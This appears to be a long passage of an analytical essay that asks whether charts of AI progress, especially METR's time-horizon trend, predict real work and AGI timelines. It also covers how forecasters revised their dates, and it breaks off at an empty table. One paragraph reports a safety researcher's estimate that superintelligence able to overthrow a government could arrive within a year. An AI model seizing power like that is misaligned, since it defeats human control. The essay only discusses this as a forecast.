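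For someone who knows nothing about what causes a trend, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. He dates the current era of AI scaling to 2019. If T is the trend's age and s the number of years ahead, the version he uses gives

chance that the trend changes within s years = s / (T + s)

At seven years old, the trend has a 22% chance of changing within two years. The result depends heavily on when the trend began.

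| Start of the trend | Approximate age | Chance of a change within 1 year | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition, 2012 | 14 years | 7% | 42% |
| Alexander's date, 2019 | 7 years | 13% | 59% |
| First reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 33% | 83% |

These percentages are only rough estimates, since choosing a starting date requires judging what counts as the same trend. But they are fairly good for assessing the slogan. With any of the three starting dates, the trend is more likely than not to survive the next year. Over ten years, a change is more likely than not with two of the three dates, and it could be a speedup.

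### Running out of money, chips and data

A more specific objection is that the inputs will run out. Aschenbrenner agrees in a section titled "It's this decade or bust". Companies went from spending $1 million on a model to planning $100 billion clusters, and he thought $1 trillion was close to the limit. Chips have improved unusually fast because designers specialized them for AI, which they can do only once. Most of the talented people who could work on algorithms will soon be doing so.

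Rough arithmetic shows how near the limit is. Suppose the largest cluster costs $100 billion at the end of 2027 and its computing power has to grow by half an order of magnitude (about threefold) a year. Without better chips, the largest cluster would cost $1 trillion at the end of 2029 and $10 trillion at the end of 2031, about a third of what the US economy produces in a year. If each dollar bought 40% more computing every year, the cost would reach $10 trillion in late 2033 instead.

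Aschenbrenner's case for AGI this decade depends on growth in compute slowing in the next. He reasons that we don't know how many more orders of magnitude of compute AGI will take, so we should spread our uncertainty over orders of magnitude, not over years. As an invented example, if AGI is equally likely to arrive during any of the next ten orders of magnitude, and compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, the chance of AGI is 10% each year. If growth then slows to one order of magnitude every five years, the chance drops to 2% a year. AGI is therefore most likely to come while compute is growing fast, and if it hasn't come by the early 2030s, it may take a long time.

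Research on costs supports the worry about inputs. Nagy and colleagues found that a straight line on a log plot of cost against time predicted costs about as well as Wright's law, which says that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This was because production had usually grown exponentially. If cost is proportional to cumulative production to the power −w, and cumulative production grows at a rate g, cost falls at the rate w × g a year. When g drops, the line flattens, even if each doubling still cuts costs by the same percentage. AI's trendlines may likewise depend on investment continuing to grow exponentially.

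Training data is another possible limit. In June 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, that companies were already using all the readily available text. Transcribing every video on YouTube would yield less than the 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) that Meta had used to train Llama 3. They thought there might be a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none.

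Aschenbrenner had called the same shortage a "data wall" that could stop progress. He guessed that companies would get past it by having models practice on problems and learn from their mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that approach to work well only in exceptional areas, such as games and perhaps programming.

Both were partly right. Training runs kept growing and reasoning models kept improving, so scaling had not ended. But the fastest measured gains since then have been on programming and math problems with checkable answers, which is roughly where the critics expected practice to help.

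Another reply is that developers can switch to a different input or measure. *Scaling laws and likely limits to AI* points out that computer makers never wanted denser transistors for their own sake. When density ran into limits, they found other ways to make computers more useful, and AI developers could do the same. That is a good reason to expect AI to keep improving, but a weaker reason to trust any particular chart, because progress could continue after the line on that chart goes flat.

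### No warning before the end

Even if a trend is likely to last, its past values may give no sign of when it will stop. Narayanan and Kapoor give the examples of processor clock speeds, which stopped rising in the 2000s, and airplane speeds, which stopped in the 1970s. Chip makers decided that faster clocks cost too much and no longer helped much, and airlines came to care more about fuel than speed. Nobody could have predicted these business decisions from the earlier data.

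This is the best of the general objections, because collecting more points on the same line can't resolve it. Farmer and Lafond's work partly addresses it. Some of the technologies they studied also changed course abruptly, and the errors they measured include those breaks. A forecaster can therefore allow for a sudden stop without predicting one, as an insurer allows for fires. But the allowance is an average over many technologies, so it is little help in predicting when a particular one will stop.

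Knowing the mechanism behind a trend might give more warning that it will change, but a simple mechanism may not be enough. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based only on time with forecasts that also used production figures. When one overestimated progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount.

Some early warnings of a slowdown in AI progress would come from outside the chart. A company planning a much larger training run has to order chips and secure electricity well in advance, so canceled orders could reveal a slowdown in compute before it showed up on the chart. There would be no comparable warning if researchers were running out of ideas.

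### The label on the axis

Aschenbrenner's graph plots effective compute against time. The claim about AI researchers comes from his labels, which compare GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school student, GPT-4 to a smart high-school student and, after another step of similar size, a future model to someone who can do AI research. He admitted that comparing AI with human intelligence was "difficult and flawed". Kurzweil had similarly labelled levels of computing power with the brains of an insect, a mouse and a human.

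Even if the line is accurate, the date could be badly wrong, because no measurement determines how high on the chart the last label belongs. If doing an AI researcher's work took two more orders of magnitude than Aschenbrenner assumed, a line rising by one order of magnitude a year would reach that level two years later. If growth had slowed to one every five years by then, the delay would be ten years.

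Narayanan and Kapoor made this objection in 2024. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, which hardly matters to users. Users care about new abilities, and no law predicts which ones the next tenfold increase in scale will bring. Narayanan and Kapoor saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI. They also accused Aschenbrenner of confusing benchmark scores with real-world usefulness, a distinction the next section examines.

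Aschenbrenner replied in a footnote that scores on practical tests also rise smoothly with a suitable measure, and that OpenAI had shown this for programming problems over a millionfold range of compute. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that abilities would be predictable if someone found a measure that changed smoothly, but thought such measures were hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills.

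METR's chart, published nine months after the essay, avoids part of this problem because it plots a measured ability. Readers still have to decide what time horizon would make an AI equivalent to an AI researcher, but people can test that by giving AI longer research tasks.

The critics' position now depends less on the trend line breaking. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming a separate, uncontrollable species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warned that anyone who had moved toward this view because GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood it.

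By November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called AI transformative and expected it to keep improving quickly. They argued that how fast people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. Someone can accept both this argument and every point on METR's chart. Their disagreement with Aschenbrenner is now mainly about what happens when the line reaches a given height.

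### One more year, or ten?

Most of these objections matter little over a single year, because companies have already committed much of the money and ordered many of the chips for the next models, and an error in the slope has little time to grow. The main risk for a one-year forecast is measuring the starting point poorly. Recent errors have been underestimates, contrary to what skeptics expected. Cotra, for example, had to raise a forecast for 2026 within two months.

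Even Aschenbrenner, who told readers to believe in straight lines, doesn't expect this one to stay straight for ten years. He thinks AI able to do AI research could fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less, which would bend the line sharply upward. If that doesn't happen, he expects growth to slow after the early 2030s as the inputs run short.

Extrapolations of METR's trend quickly become meaningless. The table starts from a time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and assumes 2,000 working hours in a year.

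| Doubling time | Horizon after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 130 hours | 1,400 hours | 2,900 years of work |
| 3.6 months | 400 hours | 20 years of work | 200 million years of work |

The figures differ by a factor of three after one year, about 29 after three years, and about 75,000 after ten. METR could tell the one-year figures apart if it had enough tasks that take people several weeks, but no one could time a person on a task as long as either ten-year figure. Someone may have good reasons to expect AGI in 2036, but the trend line isn't one of them.

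## Does the trend in the charts hold for real work?

METR's trend could hold for years and still give the wrong date for when AI will do people's jobs, because most jobs don't consist of self-contained tasks that someone with no context can start and a program can score. The chart's usefulness for predicting timelines depends on how much that difference matters and whether it matters less each year.

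### What the test tasks leave out

In the spring of 2025, METR's chart showed models completing hour-long tasks about half the time. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people were still writing their own. To find out why, Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, looked through a year of received emails, including one about a possible job, another following up an earlier conversation and a request for feedback on some work. A model could write a fluent reply to any of them, but it wouldn't know what the two people had already discussed or what Ho wanted. Giving it that context might mean recording people's conversations all day, which raises problems that a better model wouldn't solve.

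The choice of field also matters. Ho repeats an example from Tamay Besiroglu, who applied a similar analysis to chess and found that programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days. The link it draws between chess ratings and human time is speculative, but the warning is fair. Chess programs were improving, but anyone who had used their progress to predict when office work would be automated would have been decades too early.

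Developers can easily train models on software because, as with chess, a program can check the result. As Newsroom America explains, such training is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. Progress could therefore be slower on open-ended work that a person has to judge.

### METR's results away from its usual tasks

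METR's comparison across fields found the widest gap, a 40- to 100-fold difference between software and using a computer by sight, which amounts to five to seven doublings. It is less clear whether the rates of improvement also differ. Thomas Kwa of METR, commenting on Ho's essay, wrote that they varied significantly between fields. Another commenter expected slower progress on tests closer to economic output. Kwa predicted instead that these tests would be harder by a constant factor and that AI performance on them would improve at similar rates.

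In August 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects, and people reviewed the results. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was fit to merge as it stood. Even the code that passed was thinly tested, poorly formatted or otherwise low in quality, and needed another 20 to 30 minutes of human work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task. Eighteen tasks are few and the model is old, but the result shows that work can pass automatic scoring and still be unfinished.

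By the middle of 2026, models could do much longer tasks, but the contrast remained. In its June progress report, METR (2026) described MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent recreates a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks, but they were significantly weaker on challenges that called for strategic judgment, stealth or working out what an opponent would do.

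The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

News reports differ on the first task. Faisal wrote that no model had cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but the same article quotes METR's grade for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". That grade contradicts Faisal's claim but is compatible with the one about usefulness, since a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would want to run.

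METR's grade a year earlier was "clearly below the bar", so models have improved at this open-ended task too. But two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### What OpenAI's staff gave to agents

Better evidence on ordinary work comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) reported how often agents finished tasks its researchers gave them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates without human intervention, shown in the first two rows below. The other rows are rough estimates from fitting METR's success formula to the two rates in each column, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

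| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In its update, METR put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about 40 hours, roughly 18 times the October figure in the table. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks also grew quickly, doubling about every five months. That rate falls between METR's original doubling time of seven months and its recent one of 3.6 months.

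The 80% horizon hardly moved because success rates rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the fitted curve. Two success rates aren't enough to tell how agents did on 15-minute tasks, so the last row is much less reliable than the one above it.

OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated during those seven months, so better choices of task, as well as stronger models, could have raised the success rates. An average also combines tasks with very different success rates. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models.

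In an earlier post from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both reports can be true, because a system that completes some multi-day tasks may still fail at most of the half-day tasks that people actually give it.

### How Naam gets ratios of 33 and 41

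Naam used data from OpenAI and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading. At 80% success, the time horizons estimated from the charts were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Those estimated from the curve in AI 2027 were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

Because METR lacks reliable measurements for many of the newest models, these estimates start from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The conversion relies on models that have both an index score and a measured horizon. They show how many index points, p, go with one doubling of the horizon, and a newer model's horizon is then

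horizon = reference horizon × 2^((score − reference score) / p)

When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of a model's 80% horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model is expected to complete 80% of the time. GPT-5 scores 150, and METR originally estimated its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. At 5 points per doubling, a model scoring 169, the record before November 2026, would be 3.8 doublings ahead of GPT-5, with an 80% horizon of about 5.8 hours.

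Naam also compared the companies' figures with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model available on September 1, 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. If the ratio of 33 was also calculated from the 12-minute figure, the estimate for OpenAI's own model was about 6.6 hours, close to the 5.8 hours from the rough conversion.

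The 12 minutes is also close to the 16 minutes derived from OpenAI's two success rates, so Naam's figure for OpenAI looks like an accurate description of how agents did on those tasks. Its implications for METR's chart depend on three objections, which Naam lists and answers.

### Do the objections close the gap?

The Epoch index may be a poor measure for this purpose, because it combines many kinds of test and the rate of five points per doubling comes from older models. If a doubling takes seven points instead, the estimate for a model with 169 points falls from 5.8 hours to 2.7, and the gap halves. If it takes four, the gap nearly doubles.

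But part of the gap doesn't depend on the index. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 70 minutes, six times OpenAI's internal figure of 12 minutes from later in the year, so a better index could change the ratio of 33 a good deal without removing the gap.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best AI can do. Mowshowitz offers some support for this, pointing out that Anthropic's unreleased models are ahead of its public ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't calculate a comparable horizon.

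This objection applies mainly to the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best model from any company with work at OpenAI and Google. For the ratios of 33 and 41, Naam matched the estimates to the models concerned. Those ratios are about a quarter as large, so one laboratory's lead could explain a factor of about four in the larger ratios, but not the rest.

The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious. An employee may ask for something nobody could do, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea behind the request is wrong, and each such task counts as a failure for the agent. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and an ordinary agent would have no 80% horizon. The table repeats the October calculation after removing an assumed share of impossible tasks, but OpenAI's true share is unknown.

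| Assumed share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 78 minutes |

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be nearly five times as long, and Naam's ratio of 33 would fall to about seven. The 50% horizon would be only 2.5 times as long. The 30% assumption is generous, and adding an assumption of seven index points per doubling would leave only a two- or threefold gap.

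METR's method also favors people over agents, because it doesn't count failed human attempts. In the original study, human testers succeeded on only about half of the hour-long tasks, as Ho notes, though many failed because they lacked expertise or gave up. A fair comparison would need to include how often OpenAI's own researchers finish the tasks they now delegate.

But success on delegated tasks probably overstates what agents could do with all of a researcher's work, because researchers are likely to keep the tasks they expect an agent to ruin. Impossible tasks also can't explain why agents would do so much worse on inference code than on checking training runs, unless inference work contains far more of them. Naam is right that the tasks agents can reliably take over at these companies are much shorter than the hours on the chart, but the data can't support a ratio as precise as 33.

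### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that people have already paid for, in fields such as architecture, game development, animation and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the files and the work that a human professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours. People, rather than an automatic test, judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

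In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%.

These scores are also lower than the chart would suggest. GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of 40 hours, so METR's formula would predict that it succeeds on 70% to 80% of 11.5-hour tasks, depending on how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. It succeeded on about 21% of projects with a median length of 11.5 hours, so length can't be the main obstacle. Many of the projects need visual work, which models are weaker at, and a paying client notices faults that a test program would miss.

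The growth, on the other hand, was at least as fast as METR's. Going from 2.5% to 41.3% multiplies the odds of success by 27, or nearly five doublings in a little over a year. In METR's formula, doubling the odds corresponds to doubling the horizon when the steepness k is 1, which would mean the horizon doubled about every 2.6 months. This estimate is rough because the starting score was only about six projects out of 240, but only a very large error would turn this into slow growth.

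The index is strong evidence that AI progress isn't confined to automatically scored tasks. It is weaker evidence about work that depends on knowing a particular workplace, because a freelance brief, like a METR task, has to contain what a stranger needs to know. Otherwise the client couldn't send the work to a freelancer.

### A later date, a slower slope or a different unit

Suppose real tasks are harder than METR's by a constant factor c, as Kwa predicted. An hour on METR's axis is then a different unit from an hour of real work. The slope is unchanged, and real work reaches any given horizon later by

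delay = D × log₂ c

where D is the doubling time.

| Ratio between the horizons | Delay if D is 3.6 months | Delay if D is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3, after generous corrections to Naam's figure | 6 months | 11 months |
| 18, from OpenAI's success rates at 50% | 15 months | 29 months |
| 33, Naam's figure for OpenAI at 80% | 18 months | 35 months |
| 133, Naam's comparison with the best model | 25 months | 49 months |

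A different unit therefore implies a later date for anyone who reads "a year of work" on the chart as a year of ordinary work. But even a ratio of 33 delays the date by only one and a half to three years.

A slower slope would matter much more, because the delay would keep growing. If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks continued to double every five months, it would reach 2,000 hours in late 2030, while METR's recent trend would reach that level in the summer of 2028. Naam argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The fit to OpenAI's success rates also shows slow growth at 80%, but it shows fast growth at 50%, and four months of data with a changing mix of tasks can't establish whether the gap is widening. The Remote Labor Index suggests a slope at least as steep as METR's. Nobody has measured a slope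 for judgment tasks.

There is good evidence that the unit differs between the chart and real work, and that dates for real work should be later than a literal reading of the chart gives. The evidence on whether progress is also slower in real work is weak and mixed. The case for slower progress is strongest where people need high reliability or where nobody can check the result automatically.

Even an accurate horizon for real tasks wouldn't show when AI will replace a worker. Narayanan argues that people will hand over anything they can specify as a task and keep the essential work in between, which is hard to formalize. He notes that many software companies still need engineers even though AI already writes nearly all their code. He admits this precedent is no guarantee, but it fits what OpenAI's staff said in interviews. According to The Rundown AI, they criticized the agents' research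 judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

AI could speed up research well before its time horizons get long and it can do a researcher's job. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, although this was not a controlled experiment. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, even though agents finished fewer than half of the two- to eight-hour tasks without help.

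## Who has changed their timeline because of the charts?

A few forecasters have published dates for AI milestones, then revised them and explained why. Some cite METR's measurements as a main reason. These forecasters follow AI for a living, and most already expected AGI fairly soon. There is much less evidence that a chart has changed anyone else's timeline.

### Forecasters who revised their numbers

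In January, Cotra predicted that AI's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would stay below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would pass 40. In March, she raised her guess to over 100 hours, far above that range. METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6 prompted the change, though she didn't take the figure of 12 hours literally. She also pointed to agents that had written a C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

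Cotra revised her forecast partly because of the new data point on METR's chart and partly because of evidence she could see without it. She was also forecasting the time horizon METR would measure, not when AGI would arrive. The longest time horizon reported in November, about 40 hours, was at the top of her January range and less than half her March guess. METR had changed its tasks in between, so it's hard to say whether she had overcorrected.

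In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt pushed his timeline back, even though METR's data showed progress speeding up. At the start of that year, he had given a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and about 50% by the start of 2033. After GPT-5 came out without the much larger jump he had thought possible, he lowered these to 15% and 45%.

He reasoned directly from METR's measure, on which GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, about 8.6 doublings short of a working month (167 hours). He expected each doubling to take 170 days, so models would need four years to reach that level. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, which he gave about a 25% chance. He then expected a further gap, probably of more than a year, before AI could automate research engineering.

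Greenblatt also saw an argument for earlier dates in the same data, because steady growth made him more willing to extend the trend to 2033. But the absence of a jump mattered more to him, so his estimate still moved later. Someone who had expected AI to stall could have moved to an earlier date after seeing the same data.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who had introduced many readers to METR's chart, blamed two mistakes for his low forecasts of early 2025. He hadn't known whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between it and the older one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that on a log curve, a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

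Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This is unusually direct evidence that learning to read a log trend can change someone's forecasts. But he was forecasting test scores and revenue, and he had already argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

### The AI 2027 authors' dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, have kept the fullest record of how their timelines have changed. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their median dates for AGI, the dates by which they saw an even chance of it. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

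Kokotajlo's largest changes came long before METR's chart. His median fell from around 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 by the end of 2022. The 2070 and 2050 figures are reconstructed from probabilities he had given for 2040. The record doesn't include a reason for the 20-year drop during 2020, though OpenAI released GPT-3 in the middle of that year.

Lifland moved his forecast from 2060 in 2021 to about 2050 in July 2022, after underestimating progress on two benchmarks. By December 2024, his forecast was 2032. The table shows both forecasters' timelines from the publication of AI 2027 onward. Its April 2026 dates come from subtracting the shift of about a year and a half that the two reported.

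| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Mainly their own forecasting models |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo broadly agreed with Greenblatt; Lifland cited corrections to the model and "downlift" |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Progress slower than in AI 2027; a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | METR's faster trend, newly measured models and the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6 |

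"Downlift" probably refers to METR's trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. If so, in 2025 one METR result moved Lifland's date later, and in 2026 another moved it earlier.

Newspapers made the first of these shifts look larger than it was. In April 2025 Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but his median was 2028 because he also gave some probability to much later years. According to the AI Futures Project, articles in the Guardian, the Independent and elsewhere compared the old most likely year with a median, or with the output of a model run with Lifland's settings. Measuring a change in beliefs requires comparing the same statistic for the same milestone.

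The best-documented case of METR's data changing a timeline is the April 2026 revision in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The update forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They called METR's trend the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting when AI would automate coding.

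Kokotajlo and Lifland had both assumed a current doubling time of 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened it to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo also decided that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year instead of three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A simple exponential shows roughly how much each of his changes mattered. From Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a three-year horizon is 12.3 doublings away. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to four brings the date forward by about 18 months, and lowering the target to one year brings it forward by another six. By this rough estimate, METR's slope accounts for about three quarters of the shift and his impression of the model accounts for the rest. His full forecast assumes faster than exponential growth, so its dates are earlier and its total shift was smaller.

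They also mentioned evidence unrelated to METR. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Researchers at AI companies kept telling them that automated AI research was close. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had found that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

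By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had reduced their reliance on METR's chart. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they explained that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how sharply the trend should bend upward, which can change the predicted date a great deal.

They now preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially, the wait is

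wait = D × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

where D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made these programmers twice as fast, that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast, and that D was five months. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. His overall median was earlier, November 2027, while Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

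So the authors were still extending a trend line, but a different one. The evidence for the new line came partly from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speedup. Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a footnote that the authors may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

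### The shift of November 2026

A larger change followed within three months. On November 5, METR published its report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

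Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the biggest influence on their timeline. METR had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of Anthropic's roughly twofold speedup, from which they calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive forecast, from August, had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

This METR result came from three months of work inside Anthropic, not from the task-length chart. The report did include a trend chart, but it tracked a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index for Anthropic's models. According to Mowshowitz, the chart's data points for unreleased models ruled out a one-time jump at Mythos with no lasting change in the pace of progress.

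Mowshowitz (2026) had expected results like these and changed his timeline only slightly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he asked people who were changing theirs a lot whether they were really so sensitive to the exact points on the graph. OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, so people may have changed their timelines because they heard it from an organization they trusted more.

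Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast many AI researchers follow, would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. On November 13, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel called the speed of AI's progress in mathematics "a really important update". In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argued that AI research resembles the mathematics that models do best, because progress in both often comes from persistence and combining existing ideas. He also cited the AI companies' own figures and METR's report on Anthropic.

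Other people changed their minds after listening to someone. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on November 16, a prominent AI safety researcher gave a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless development slowed. The next day, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that the interview had added to a shift that recent events had already begun. Anyone Häggström then persuaded would be several steps away from any data.

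METR's big update to the task-length chart came out on November 20, after all these announcements. It may have reinforced the new views, but it can't have caused them.

Some well-informed people still have longer timelines. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

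People can expect the same trend on a chart and still have timelines this far apart. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but still have a long timeline, because they think the scores are weak evidence about human-level AI. It names this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the company Erdil co-founded. Someone with that view would have little reason to change their timeline when a new data point follows the trend.

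### A survey about METR's own measure

The best evidence on a larger group comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have predicted unusually well in the past. It asked them how long the 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026 and when a model would reach eight hours. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

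The doubling times in the table are calculated from the medians, treating each year as its midpoint.

| Group | Median forecast for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time until then | Median year for eight hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 15 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 34 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 89 months |

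For the rest of 2026, all three groups expected a doubling time close to METR's original seven months. After that, every group expected a sharp slowdown. If they had continued the seven-month trend from 1.5 hours, their forecasts would have reached eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The calculation combines medians from two questions, so it doesn't describe any one person's expectations. But the pattern looks like the flattening that Harvey and Reimers found in people's sales forecasts.

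Even the short-term forecasts were soon out of date. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was almost as long as the experts had forecast for the end of the year, more than seven months away.

The panel's dates for AGI were much later than its dates for eight-hour tasks. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The institute asked whether most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and if so, when.

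The median expert gave an 80% chance that they would. If they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. Without the assumption, the year by which the experts gave a 50% chance would be later, probably in the second half of the 2050s. These experts expected models to handle a full day's programming task about 20 years before AGI, so changing their forecast for that task by a year or two wouldn't necessarily change their AGI forecast much.

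To see whether opinions had changed, the institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to levels on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

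| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
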